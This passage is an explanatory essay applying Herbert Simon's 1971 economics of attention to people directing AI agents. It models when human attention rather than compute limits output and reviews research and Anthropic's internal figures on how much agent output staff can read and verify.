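# Herbert Simon's economics of attention applied to directing AI systems

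## Simon's claim that information uses up attention

The economics of attention is the study of how people and organizations use attention, which they cannot easily get more of. Attention here means the time and mental effort a person can give to taking in information and deciding what to do about it. The best-known statement of the subject is Herbert Simon's 1971 talk, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who worked in economics, psychology and early artificial intelligence, and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. He argued in the talk that plentiful information makes attention scarce, and that organizations should therefore try to save it.

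Simon's argument can now be applied to AI systems, because people need attention to set the systems' goals, answer their questions and judge their work. Buying more computers makes the systems faster and more numerous, but it does not give people more time to direct them. If Simon was right about offices, human attention may at some point limit AI systems more than computing power does. But Simon's examples were ministers, managers and newspaper readers, so his original claim needs to be clear before it is extended to AI.

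### The 1971 argument

Simon thought information uses up attention roughly as rabbits use up lettuce. He began with neighbors who had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, one male and one female, and the neighborhood soon had many rabbits and little lettuce. In the published talk, as quoted in *Information and Attention* (2025), he said that information "consumes the attention of its recipients", and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". When attention is scarce, someone has to decide how to divide it, and Simon asked how firms and government agencies could conserve their attention and allocate it well.

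Simon's claim that information uses up attention is a little stronger than the reasoning behind it. Adding books to a library doesn't reduce anyone's hours, and an unopened report takes almost none of its recipient's attention. Abundance does harm only if people can't ignore the surplus without effort, or are unwilling to. Ignoring it does take effort, because telling whether a document deserves reading usually requires reading some of it. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's explanation for the unwillingness, which is that attitudes toward information "reflect the culture of poverty". Simon's generation had grown up on the story of Abraham Lincoln walking miles to borrow a book. People with that upbringing find it hard to throw a bound volume away, and some feel obliged to read whatever reaches them, habits that made sense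 when books were rare but do harm when photocopiers are everywhere.

Simon then argued that in an information-rich world, most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. He told friends to recalculate what the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions. In an invented example, a reader who pays one dollar for a paper, spends 45 minutes on it and values an hour at 20 dollars bears a total cost of 16 dollars, of which one dollar goes to the publisher.

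Caulfield's gloss on the claim shows that it depends on the number of readers. If a text costs *C* to produce and send, and *N* people each spend *t* hours on it at *w* dollars an hour, the total cost is *C* + *Ntw*. For a newspaper, *N* is so large that *Ntw* far exceeds *C*. For a careful letter to one colleague, *C* may well be larger, since the letter can take longer to write than to read. AI output is an unusual case that Simon did not discuss. It often has only one reader, but it takes hardly any human time to produce, so reading it still accounts for nearly all the human time spent.

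Simon's example of an organization getting this wrong was a foreign office. Its teletypes, the machines that printed incoming dispatches, fell behind whenever world events were lively. The office saw this as a communications crisis and replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently no one asked whether the people who read the dispatches, up to and including the foreign minister, could get through the larger volume. Simon used the term "information-processing system" for both the machines and the minister. In those terms, the office had increased the capacity of one system that fed into another with less capacity, so the backlog moved from the machines to the readers' desks. A late dispatch can be a serious matter, and faster printing would have helped if someone had then picked out the urgent items, but the office bought the printers without arranging for anyone to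 do that.

Simon drew a design rule from cases like this. A new subsystem, whether a computer or a new unit of staff, reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it "absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces" or, as he put it more plainly, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". He called such a system an information condenser. It can either receive and store material that others would otherwise have to receive, or filter and transform material so that the output takes fewer hours of attention than the input did. Simon thought designers should begin with how much information a system allows an organization to withhold from its other members, rather than with the information it will supply, which is where they conventionally begin.

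The words "previously received by others" matter because a unit can save people's attention only by taking over reading they already do. Suppose ten officials each spend an hour a day on the same dispatches, and a new unit reads the dispatches for them and sends each official a ten-minute digest. Together the officials save 500 minutes a day. If the unit also reads a stack of foreign newspapers that no official ever opened and sends round a ten-minute summary, the officials spend another 100 minutes a day reading it. The summary may be worth that time, but it doesn't save anyone's attention, however much it condenses the newspapers.

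The rule also doesn't settle whether a system is any good. It gives a condition for saving attention, and a unit that discarded everything it received would meet it. Simon clearly wanted more than that. A quarter of a century later, in *The future of information systems*, Simon (1997) still held that improving information systems meant conserving attention, so that people could give it to the information most relevant to their decisions. He wrote that designers would need operations research, artificial intelligence and psychologists' findings about human capacities to do this.

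### Why a person cannot simply attend to more at once

In his 1971 argument, Simon assumed that attending to one thing means neglecting another. He had already defended that premise in a reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer simulations of thought lacked emotion and pursued one goal at a time, whereas people have many motives at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, answered that a processor that does only a few things at a time can still serve many goals, and that the human nervous system is basically such a processor.

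"A few things at a time" is vague without a unit of content and a unit of time. Simon used about a tenth of a second as the unit of time, because the simplest reflexes take that long. His unit of content was the "chunk," a single familiar symbol such as a digit or a short word. He then postulated that the processes running in a tenth of a second affect only a few chunks, about seven by the psychologist George Miller's estimate. Anything interesting takes much longer. Memorizing one pair of nonsense syllables takes around 30 seconds, and not much else can happen meanwhile. A person can deal with forty matters in a day without contradicting the postulate.

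Simon gave two kinds of reason for it. One was evidence from the laboratory and ordinary life that people can hold only a few chunks in attention together. He claimed only that certain processes require attention and that few of them fit into it at once, not that everything in the brain works this way. His other reason was an argument about coordination, which would apply to a machine as much as to a brain. When two components run in parallel and depend on each other's results, each leaves its results in a memory for the other to pick up. To behave coherently, each must in some sense track how fresh the other's results are, and the more often they interact, the more exact the timing has to be. Something must therefore synchronize them, and that synchronizer will itself work serially. Most human behavior draws on much of the body at once and so constantly needs synchronizing, which is why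 it is hard to pat one's head while rubbing one's stomach.

A serial processor can serve many goals by queuing them. According to Simon, a queue is good enough if the total time the goals require is, on average, a small fraction of the time available, and each goal arises well before it becomes urgent. Otherwise, the system also needs a way to interrupt itself, so some processing must go on almost continuously to notice when an interruption is due. Simon identified this interrupt mechanism with much of what people call emotion. He also observed that if alarms keep coming, each one breaks off the response to the last, and no organized response gets finished. Practice can reduce these interruptions. A cyclist who at first keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road learns to do both.

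Organizations can partly overcome the limits of individual attention by dividing work among many people. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, trace this idea to Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and his 1958 book with James March. On their account, an organization saves attention in two main ways. Decisions at higher levels narrow the choices that people lower down have to consider, and the division of labor gives each person a task small enough to attend to. Simon also expected people to need less supervision as they learned. In Simonsen's summary of *Administrative Behavior* (*Herbert A. Simon*, 1994), training prepares a member to decide well "without the need for constant exercise of authority or advice".

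These devices do not remove the need for someone to fit the parts together. Simon called attention "the chief bottleneck in organizational activity", as quoted in Thinkers50's *Leaders know what matters*, and added that the bottleneck gets narrower toward the top. The coordination argument of 1967 may explain why. A ministry can hire more people to read dispatches at the same time, but it cannot so easily hire more ministers, because several ministers deciding one policy would have to keep each other informed, and that would take up the attention the extra ministers were supposed to supply. This reasoning extends the 1967 paper, which deals with a single nervous system. Simon was interested in organizations too, and in 1973 he published "Applying Information Technology to Organization Design" in *Public Administration Review*, an article Simonsen draws on for an account of Simon's views on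 design.

### Deutsch and Shubik reply

Simon gave his talk as part of a panel, and another speaker, the political scientist Karl Deutsch, thought he had oversimplified what attention involves. Deutsch listed six operations in attending to something. A person recognizes that something deserves notice, perhaps because it is unfamiliar or does not fit; tracks it; interprets it by asking what it resembles; decides on a response; carries out the response; and learns from the result whether it was the right one.

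This matters for the condenser rule because a filter helps mostly with the work at the start of the list. A minister who receives half as many dispatches has half as many to check for importance. But if the filter has worked, it has kept all the dispatches that call for interpretation and decision, so the minister may spend as long deciding as before, even if the reading takes half the time.

Deutsch's other complaint was about memory. People can't say what a thing resembles without remembering other things, and Deutsch had reservations about Simon's willingness to drop large parts of what universities teach for the sake of economy. He warned that if we strip away too much history, "many of our abstractions may lose meaning". Organizations face the same difficulty, and their memory is expensive. Caulfield reconstructs Deutsch's remedy as a network with some redundancy, in which more than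 one part of the organization holds a piece of information, so that no single bottleneck can eliminate it.

Redundancy can greatly reduce the number of important items that are missed. If one filter wrongly discards a tenth of them, two such filters will both discard only a hundredth, provided they make their mistakes independently. Two clerks with the same training and blind spot may do little better than one. The recipient also has more to get through, because two filters together pass on more items, some of them twice. Deutsch and Simon do conflict on this point. Under Simon's rule, every duplicate counts against the system, whereas Deutsch was willing to accept duplicates as insurance. Caulfield sides largely with Deutsch, finding Simon far too trusting of technology and too fond of leanness. That criticism seems fair where a missed item could be a disaster, but duplicate filtering would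 be excessive for a newspaper.

The economist Martin Shubik made a similar point to Simon's but took it further. He said that the best information system is "not necessarily the one which processes the most data", and gave the protection of ordinary stockholders as an example. Sending them full, detailed accounts does not protect them, and a swindler can use the details and footnotes they do not understand to cheat them. Unlike Simon's foreign minister, who lacked time, Shubik's stockholder lacks the knowledge to use the time and faces somebody who may want to waste it. A shorter document does not help if the swindler is the one who shortens it. So a condenser has to be trustworthy as well as brief, and its reader has to be able to judge whether it can be trusted.

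Anthony Oettinger, who summed up Simon's contribution at the session, thought the principles were deep and left it to others to apply them to particular organizations, as later writers have done. *Condensing The Iceberg* discusses both the condenser passage and the more famous line about poverty. Economists have built formal models in which noticing things takes effort. *Information and Attention* draws advice for running projects from the talk, including that people close to a problem should solve it themselves and know which conditions require them to call for help. That advice is sensible, but it is inferred from Simon's ideas rather than stated in his talk.

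### From receiving information to directing AI systems

Applying the argument to AI takes a similar inference. Simon's rule explicitly covers computers, so it applies to an AI system that reads a hundred reports and hands over a page. Whether a given tool passes the test has to be measured. But many AI systems now do a task from start to finish, and the person is then more like a manager than a reader. In this report, "direction" means the human work of setting an AI system's goals, answering its questions, judging its output and stepping in, and a "director" is a person who does this for one or more systems.

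Suppose a director asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to rewrite a firm's accounting program. To set the goal, the director has to say what the new program must do and what it must leave alone. Partway through, the agent asks whether anyone still uses an old file format, and the director has to find out and answer. When the agent finishes, the director examines the program and decides whether to accept it. If the agent starts deleting records along the way, the director has to stop it.

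These four jobs draw on attention differently, as Simon's 1967 paper helps to show. A director can choose when to set a goal and, within limits, when to judge the result, so these jobs can wait in a queue. The agent's questions arrive on the agent's schedule, and if the agent can do nothing until it has an answer, it sits idle while the question waits. Stepping in may never be necessary, but to do it in time the director must keep watching what the agent does, or have something else watch it. A director can therefore use a good deal of attention on being ready to intervene, even in a week when nothing goes wrong.

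The condenser rule also needs some changes before it fits AI agents. Simon compared the information a system puts out with the information that others had been receiving. An agent that writes a program puts out thousands of lines that nobody received before, so under the rule it saves no attention, even though writing the program by hand would have taken a great deal of it. A better comparison for this case is between the attention needed to direct the agent and the attention the person would have used doing the task. By that measure, an agent can produce a lot of reading and still save its director time, but only if somebody would otherwise have done the work. When an agent does something that no one would have attempted, the director's time is an added demand, like the ten minutes on the foreign newspapers, and the result has to justify it.

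How much this matters depends partly on what sort of AI systems people build. In the influential 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks, including the development of new services. Many earlier writers had imagined advanced AI as a single agent with far-reaching goals of its own. Drexler's services could together do anything a superintelligent agent could do, but people would supply the ends. An agent with its own goals could decide what to do next without anyone's attention, whereas services need someone to decide on a result and ask for it. The number of services can also grow with the supply of computers while the number of people stays about the same. Drexler did not think that human oversight need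 slow technical progress, and his model allows for services that advise people, set out options and check the work of other services. Most tasks would then pass from one service to another without a person in between. People would still choose the ends and judge whether the results meet them, which are the kind of decisions that remain after filtering in Deutsch's account of attention.

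## When human attention, not compute, limits AI output

When people choose the goals, AI services can do only as much useful work as people have time to request and judge. That work is also limited by compute, the processing power AI systems run on. Either could be the limit, and the claim that attention is the bottleneck means little unless some observation could show it to be false. Economists make such claims precise by writing output as a function of its inputs and asking what happens when one input grows and the other stays fixed.

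### A fixed amount of attention per task

In the simplest case, every task takes a set amount of compute and a set amount of the director's attention, and neither can stand in for the other. Then:

completed tasks = min(compute ÷ compute per task, attention ÷ attention per task)

The "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a director has 360 minutes a day for direction, each task needs 15 of them, and the firm has enough compute for 100 tasks a day. The director has time for 24 tasks, so the firm completes 24, and the compute for the other 76 sits idle. Doubling the compute would not raise output. Attention is the binding input here, meaning that its shortage currently limits output and more of any other input adds little.

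If better tools cut the attention each task needs to 10 minutes, the firm completes 36 tasks. At 5 minutes it would complete 72, and at 3.6 minutes it would reach 100, the most its compute allows. A further cut to 2 minutes would free 160 minutes of the director's day, but the firm would complete no extra tasks.

The shadow price of attention is the value of the extra output that one more unit of attention would allow. If a task takes 15 minutes of the director's attention and is worth 300 dollars when finished, the shadow price is 20 dollars a minute, or 1,200 dollars an hour, regardless of the director's salary. A one-hour meeting means four fewer finished tasks. As better tools reduce the attention each task needs, the shadow price rises to 30 dollars a minute at 10 minutes a task and about 83 dollars just above 3.6 minutes. Below 3.6 minutes, compute limits output instead, and the shadow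 price falls to zero. Real tasks differ from one another, so the drop would be less abrupt.

One can test this claim by adding compute alone, then attention alone, and seeing which raises output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI that speeds up AI research could keep accelerating, suggests a similar test for AI companies. Ideally, companies would give teams random amounts of research labor and compute. Because that is expensive, the paper also suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. In the example, doubling attention gives 48 tasks, doubling compute gives 24, and doubling both gives 48.

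Extra compute can raise output if the firm uses it to run a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes. If the director then needs 10 minutes a task instead of 15, output rises from 24 tasks to 36. The compute has replaced some of the director's attention, which the fixed-amounts formula doesn't allow for, so the increase doesn't show that compute was the limit.

### When compute can replace attention

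The usual way to allow for replacement is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. With output *Y*, compute *K* and attention *A*, it is:

Y = (g·K^r + (1 − g)·A^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight *g* sets how much compute matters relative to attention. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 the function becomes the "min" formula. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

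The case σ = 1/2 describes a job with two steps, done one after the other, so the total time is the sum of the times for each step. If agents do their step a hundred times faster and the person's step takes as long as before, the job still takes at least as long as the person's step.

The table gives output when attention stays fixed and compute grows, with *g* = 1/2 and everything starting at 1.

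| σ | Compute × 1 | Compute × 2 | Compute × 10 | Compute × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.25 |

Doubling compute gives nearly the same result in the last three rows, so they would be hard to tell apart in a small experiment. Their results differ clearly only after compute has grown a great deal. With σ at 0.5, output can never exceed 2 no matter how much compute the firm buys, while with σ at 1 or above, output has no upper limit.

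A high shadow price therefore doesn't prove that attention is the limit. In the σ = 2 row, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the value of an extra unit of attention from 0.5 to 2.75, even though compute replaces attention easily. Attention's share of output is a better indicator. It falls from half to about 9% in that row, but rises to about 99% when σ is 0.5. A sharp rise in directors' pay wouldn't by itself show which theory is right, because both predict it.

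The elasticity of substitution between compute and human effort is symmetric. If the two are strong complements, whichever is scarcer limits output, so evidence of complementarity supports the view that compute is the bottleneck as much as the view that attention is. Deciding between these views requires knowing both how easily one input can replace the other and which is scarcer.

### The case that people are the limit

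The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most developed argument that humans are the limit in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They think AI is making work cheap to do while checking it stays expensive, so the limit on growth is people's capacity to verify results, audit behavior and take responsibility.

The model orders tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Automating task *i* costs *i*/*K*, so more compute (a higher *K*) makes every task cheaper to automate. Verifying it costs *wt*/*S*, where *w* is the cost of an expert's time, *t* is how long it takes for the work's true quality to become clear, and *S* is the expert's experience. A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a human wage, and can afford to verify it if verification costs less than a budget *B*.

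Suppose an expert's time costs 100 dollars an hour, *S* is 10 and the budget is 500 dollars. A program that fails within an hour if it is wrong costs 10 dollars to verify. A business plan whose flaws take a thousand hours (about six weeks) to appear costs 10,000 dollars to verify, which the firm can't afford. As compute grows, the cost of automating both tasks falls toward zero, but the cost of verification doesn't depend on *K*, so the firm still can't afford to check the business plan. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate such work anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the damage.

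Catalini and colleagues also expect people's experience to decline. People gain experience by doing the work, and in the simplified version of the model its long-run level is proportional to the time they spend on measurable work and deliberate practice. If automation halves that time, experience eventually halves and every verification costs twice as much. They cite Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their prediction, but it will take years to learn whether the people who missed those jobs turn out to be worse at checking AI output.

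Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification capacity strictly caps the value AI can create, but their equations don't quite produce a cap. The equations combine human steering with measurable work at an elasticity of exactly 1, chosen because it is tractable, and at that elasticity output keeps growing when attention is fixed. The model also treats verification as a share of agents' labor, without counting the hours it takes. If people can afford to verify 40% of what agents do, then 40% counts as productive whether there are a thousand agents or a million, and checking the work of a million takes no more human time. They argue more convincingly in prose that someone who can judge one agent's output runs out of time when there are a hundred agents. A model that counted the minutes spent on each verified task would have a real cap, as in the example of the director with 360 minutes.

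In the model, unverified work does harm in proportion to the number of agents. Because the number of agents is proportional to capital, this harm reduces capital much as faster depreciation would. That is a reason to check more, but it doesn't mean that output can't grow without more checking.

The argument also depends on compute being unable to replace human attention in verification. Catalini and colleagues consider firms that use AI to check AI, and they accept that the cost of doing so would fall toward zero. But they object that an AI checker built like the AI it checks will share its blind spots. They model this as a penalty, which they assume is much larger than 1. If the penalty were small, compute could replace attention in verification, and the human limit would mostly go away.

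Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organization called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

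Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. This is good evidence that more compute would not be enough, but weaker evidence that attention is the limit. An official who has to read a thousand-page application is short of attention, and a second official would help. But if a side effect takes two years to appear, the trial lasts two years however many people watch it. Human and organizational change covers attention, elapsed time, rules and habits, and Simon's economics of attention addresses only the first.

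Kapoor and colleagues also treat a bottleneck as a place to start work. They ask whether simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could organize themselves differently. In the example, this means asking why a task needs 15 minutes. Their position is therefore compatible with a limit that is severe today but much weaker after a reorganization.

### The case that compute is the limit, or that attention is replaceable

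Compute is most likely to limit output in AI companies' own research, since experiments on large models use so much of it. Cunningham and colleagues collect much of the evidence. By one estimate, about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Limits on power and capital may also slow growth in the supply of compute, and local opposition ended at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

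These figures make it unlikely that leading AI companies resemble the firm with idle compute for 76 tasks, because such a firm would have no reason to buy more compute. But none of the figures measures a shortage directly. A company that needed people and compute in fixed proportions would buy more of both together, so its spending wouldn't show whether one can replace the other. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, research staff and experimental compute each grow about threefold a year, with no sign that either lagged behind the other.

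Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff. Using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, meaning that the ratio changes more than proportionally when relative prices change. Their estimate was 2.58, well above that threshold.

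They then repeated the estimate with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. As the best models grow, useful experiments on them may have to grow too, so researchers may need a certain number of these experiments, however much compute that takes. An hour of computing became cheaper over the period, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. With this change, the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make people and experiments perfect complements.

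So the same 27 observations put the elasticity either far above 1 or at about 0, and they aren't enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Even a firm estimate would cover all research labor, including the hours people then spent writing code by hand, and the attention needed to direct agents could be harder or easier to replace than that labor.

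More recent evidence concerns one use of expert attention, choosing which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and people on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

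This counts against the view that experimental judgment must come from people. A model that picks better experiments also eases the shortages of both attention and compute, because it saves the researcher's time and gets more out of each chip. Whether attention or compute limits output afterward depends on which need fell further.

However, the result depends on attention that people had already spent. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and building each problem, including its scoring code, took about 30 hours on average. Spread over 20 models with six attempts each, that is roughly 15 minutes per attempt. A researcher who needs a question answered only once can't spread the hours this way. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models tested this way fell by half or a little more, although with so few problems the drop was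 not statistically significant. The benchmark also leaves out choosing which problems are worth solving, which this report calls setting goals.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. To get the number, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

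The rise is very fast, even allowing for the fact that Claude was rating Claude. If 26% of the director's tasks in the example no longer needed attention, the average attention needed per task would fall from 15 minutes to 11.1, and output would rise from 24 tasks to about 32. That 35% gain overstates the effect, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

The calculation assumes that the firm needs its tasks in the same mix as before. If it could do only the kind that AI leads, the gain would be much larger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it could. In its model, the tasks that make up AI research are complements, and people must do some share of them. Better technology gets more research out of each unit of compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. With the first effect alone, gains slow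 because the remaining human tasks limit output, as in the σ = 0.5 row of the table. The second effect raises that limit. Going from under 1% to 26% in six months looks like the second effect, and if it continued, a limit set by attention could recede faster than directors could get used to it.

Outsiders can't easily check how far this has gone. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

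### Different limits in different activities

The two cases are compatible if different inputs can limit different kinds of work. A firm might do two kinds of work with the same director and the same machines. Moving an old program to a new language takes 10 units of compute but only a minute of the director's time, because automatic tests check the result. A legal memo takes a tenth of a unit of compute and 30 minutes of careful reading by the director. Each day, the firm has 100 units of compute and 360 minutes of the director's time.

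If the firm only moved programs, it would finish 10 a day and the director would have 350 minutes to spare. If it only wrote memos, it would finish 12 and use hardly any compute. Doing both, it can finish almost 10 programs and almost 12 memos before both attention and compute run out, so each has a shadow price. If a program and a memo are worth the same, an extra minute of attention is worth about a thirtieth of a task and an extra unit of compute about a tenth. The extra attention would go almost entirely to memos and the extra compute almost entirely to programs. The firm's engineers would therefore be right to ask for more machines, and its lawyers would be right to ask for more hours.

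Which group an activity belongs to probably depends most on how easy it is to check the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help research most where verification is easy, as in making models run faster, and less where it is hard, as in designing new architectures. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on work with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. Rejecting a paper takes a reviewer about as much attention as accepting one, so when agents fail often, each success requires much more attention than each attempt. If a review takes 15 minutes and one result in five is good, reviewers spend an average of 75 minutes per good result.

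The limit on an activity can also change. When someone writes a reliable test for work that people used to judge by eye, the work needs less attention and compute may become the limit. Lower chip prices and running costs for agents have the opposite effect. A claim that attention is the limit therefore needs to specify the activity and the date. For AI companies in 2026, there is a good case that compute limits large experiments and that attention limits work where people must decide what is worth trying or whether an unfamiliar result is right. The evidence for attention is less direct, because nobody has published an experiment that doubles the time people have to direct AI while holding compute fixed. Workplace measurements of how much AI output people can handle come closest.

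### Judgment, authority and liability

Some people would agree that humans are the limit but argue that they are short of judgment, authority, or the willingness to answer for mistakes, rather than attention. An hour of attention from someone who can't tell a good result from a bad one is of little use, and an expert who isn't allowed to approve the work can't get it accepted.

Catalini and colleagues challenge the version about judgment, which they attribute to Agrawal and co-authors, who liken AI to a "bicycle for the mind" and treat the human ability to spot opportunities and weigh outcomes as its essential complement. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents will increasingly acquire those abilities, and that people will still need time to check agents' work. The claim about agents' abilities is a forecast. TasteVal supports it for the design of experiments but does not cover the choice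 of problems.

Judgment and attention are hard to separate. In Catalini and colleagues' model, people's capacity to steer and verify is their experience multiplied by their time, so doubling either has the same effect. To find out which is short in a particular office, one could give the director another free hour. If more good work comes out, time was short. If the director spends the hour on a mathematical proof and still can't tell whether it is correct, knowledge was short, as it was for Shubik's stockholder. Someone who has the knowledge but a full diary is short of both for policy purposes, since either a second such person or a lighter diary would help.

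Authority is easier to separate from attention. Suppose company rules let the director approve only ten tasks a day. Output is then the smallest of 100, 24 and 10. The director finishes after 150 minutes, so the shadow price of attention is zero and tools that save attention would be a waste of money. Changing the rule would cost nothing and raise output to 24. Probably more often, the authorized person is busy while equally able colleagues aren't allowed to sign. That one person's attention then limits output, and letting a second person sign would double it to 48 without anybody learning anything new.

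Liability is the strongest rival to attention as the limit on AI output, and it exposes an ambiguity in how *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines the cost of verification. The paper calculates that cost by applying the expert's wage to the whole time until the truth is known. Catalini and colleagues defend this by saying that a venture capitalist remains responsible for an investment for years after making it. But the investor doesn't spend those years attending to it. Most of what the paper counts as verification cost in such a case is the cost of bearing risk, which an insurer could take on without anyone reading more. Insurance would not reduce any cost that comes from hours spent reading.

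Insurance also takes attention, because an insurer has to judge the risk before setting a premium, though one assessment may cover thousands of similar tasks. Stricter liability can also make a firm check work that it used to approve without checking. Catalini and colleagues favor stricter liability because it raises the budget for verification. When a firm's directors are already fully occupied, a bigger budget helps only if it pays for more people who can check the work. Until the firm finds them, stricter liability would reduce how much work it can release.

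## How much AI output people can read and answer

Some companies have begun to measure how much AI output their staff face and how they cope with it, and the most detailed measurements come from inside Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the faster pace of work had made human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". They may well be right, but some of their figures would look much the same at a company whose staff had attention to spare.

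### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The four researchers had access to far more data than outsiders usually do. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, they used employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards on job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees at length.

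By August 2026, the agents that employees directed in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research departments. Yet agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to give an instruction or confirm a result.

Most of Anthropic's engineers were still supervising Claude closely in August 2025. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers that month, more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work (Anthropic, 2025). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was taking about 20 actions in a row before it needed a person, up from 10 six months earlier. The total number of requests can still rise if people run more agents. For example, if each agent needs a person half as often but there are six times as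 many agents, the number of requests triples.

Respondents to that survey also estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped them with. They mentioned extra documentation, small tools and experiments that would have taken too much work by hand. Some of this was surely worth doing, but directing it took attention that nobody had previously given it.

### How long it would take to read everything

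Wilmers and colleagues estimated how many hours an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They counted tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text. As Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains, they assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. That is 15,000 words an hour, or 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the hours by 20,000 recovers the approximate number of tokens behind each estimate:

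| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour work week only reading would get through about 9% of the output. Even by reading for all 168 hours of the week, the engineer could not keep up.

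The estimate could be too low for anyone who has to read the output. People read code and contracts more slowly than ordinary prose, and deciding whether a contract is sound takes longer than reading it. But much of what agents write isn't meant for people to read. It usually includes commands the agent runs and drafts it later replaces, and some agents write mainly for other agents. Similarly, a manager with ten staff doesn't read all their emails. If a summary one hundredth as long were enough, the engineer's 424 hours would fall to a little over four.

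The reading estimate shows only that people can't check everything. They may still be able to check enough. Automatic tests can check much of an engineer's code but not a lawyer's contract, so the lawyer's 26 hours could be harder to keep up with than the engineer's 424.

### Urgent requests and meta-work

In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one employee spoke of "an army of Claudes" all asking for attention. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes complained more specifically that agents ask for trivial and serious things in the same tone. The engineer compared them to children. For one, "it's an emergency that my juice box is opened", while another has cut a finger and is bleeding.

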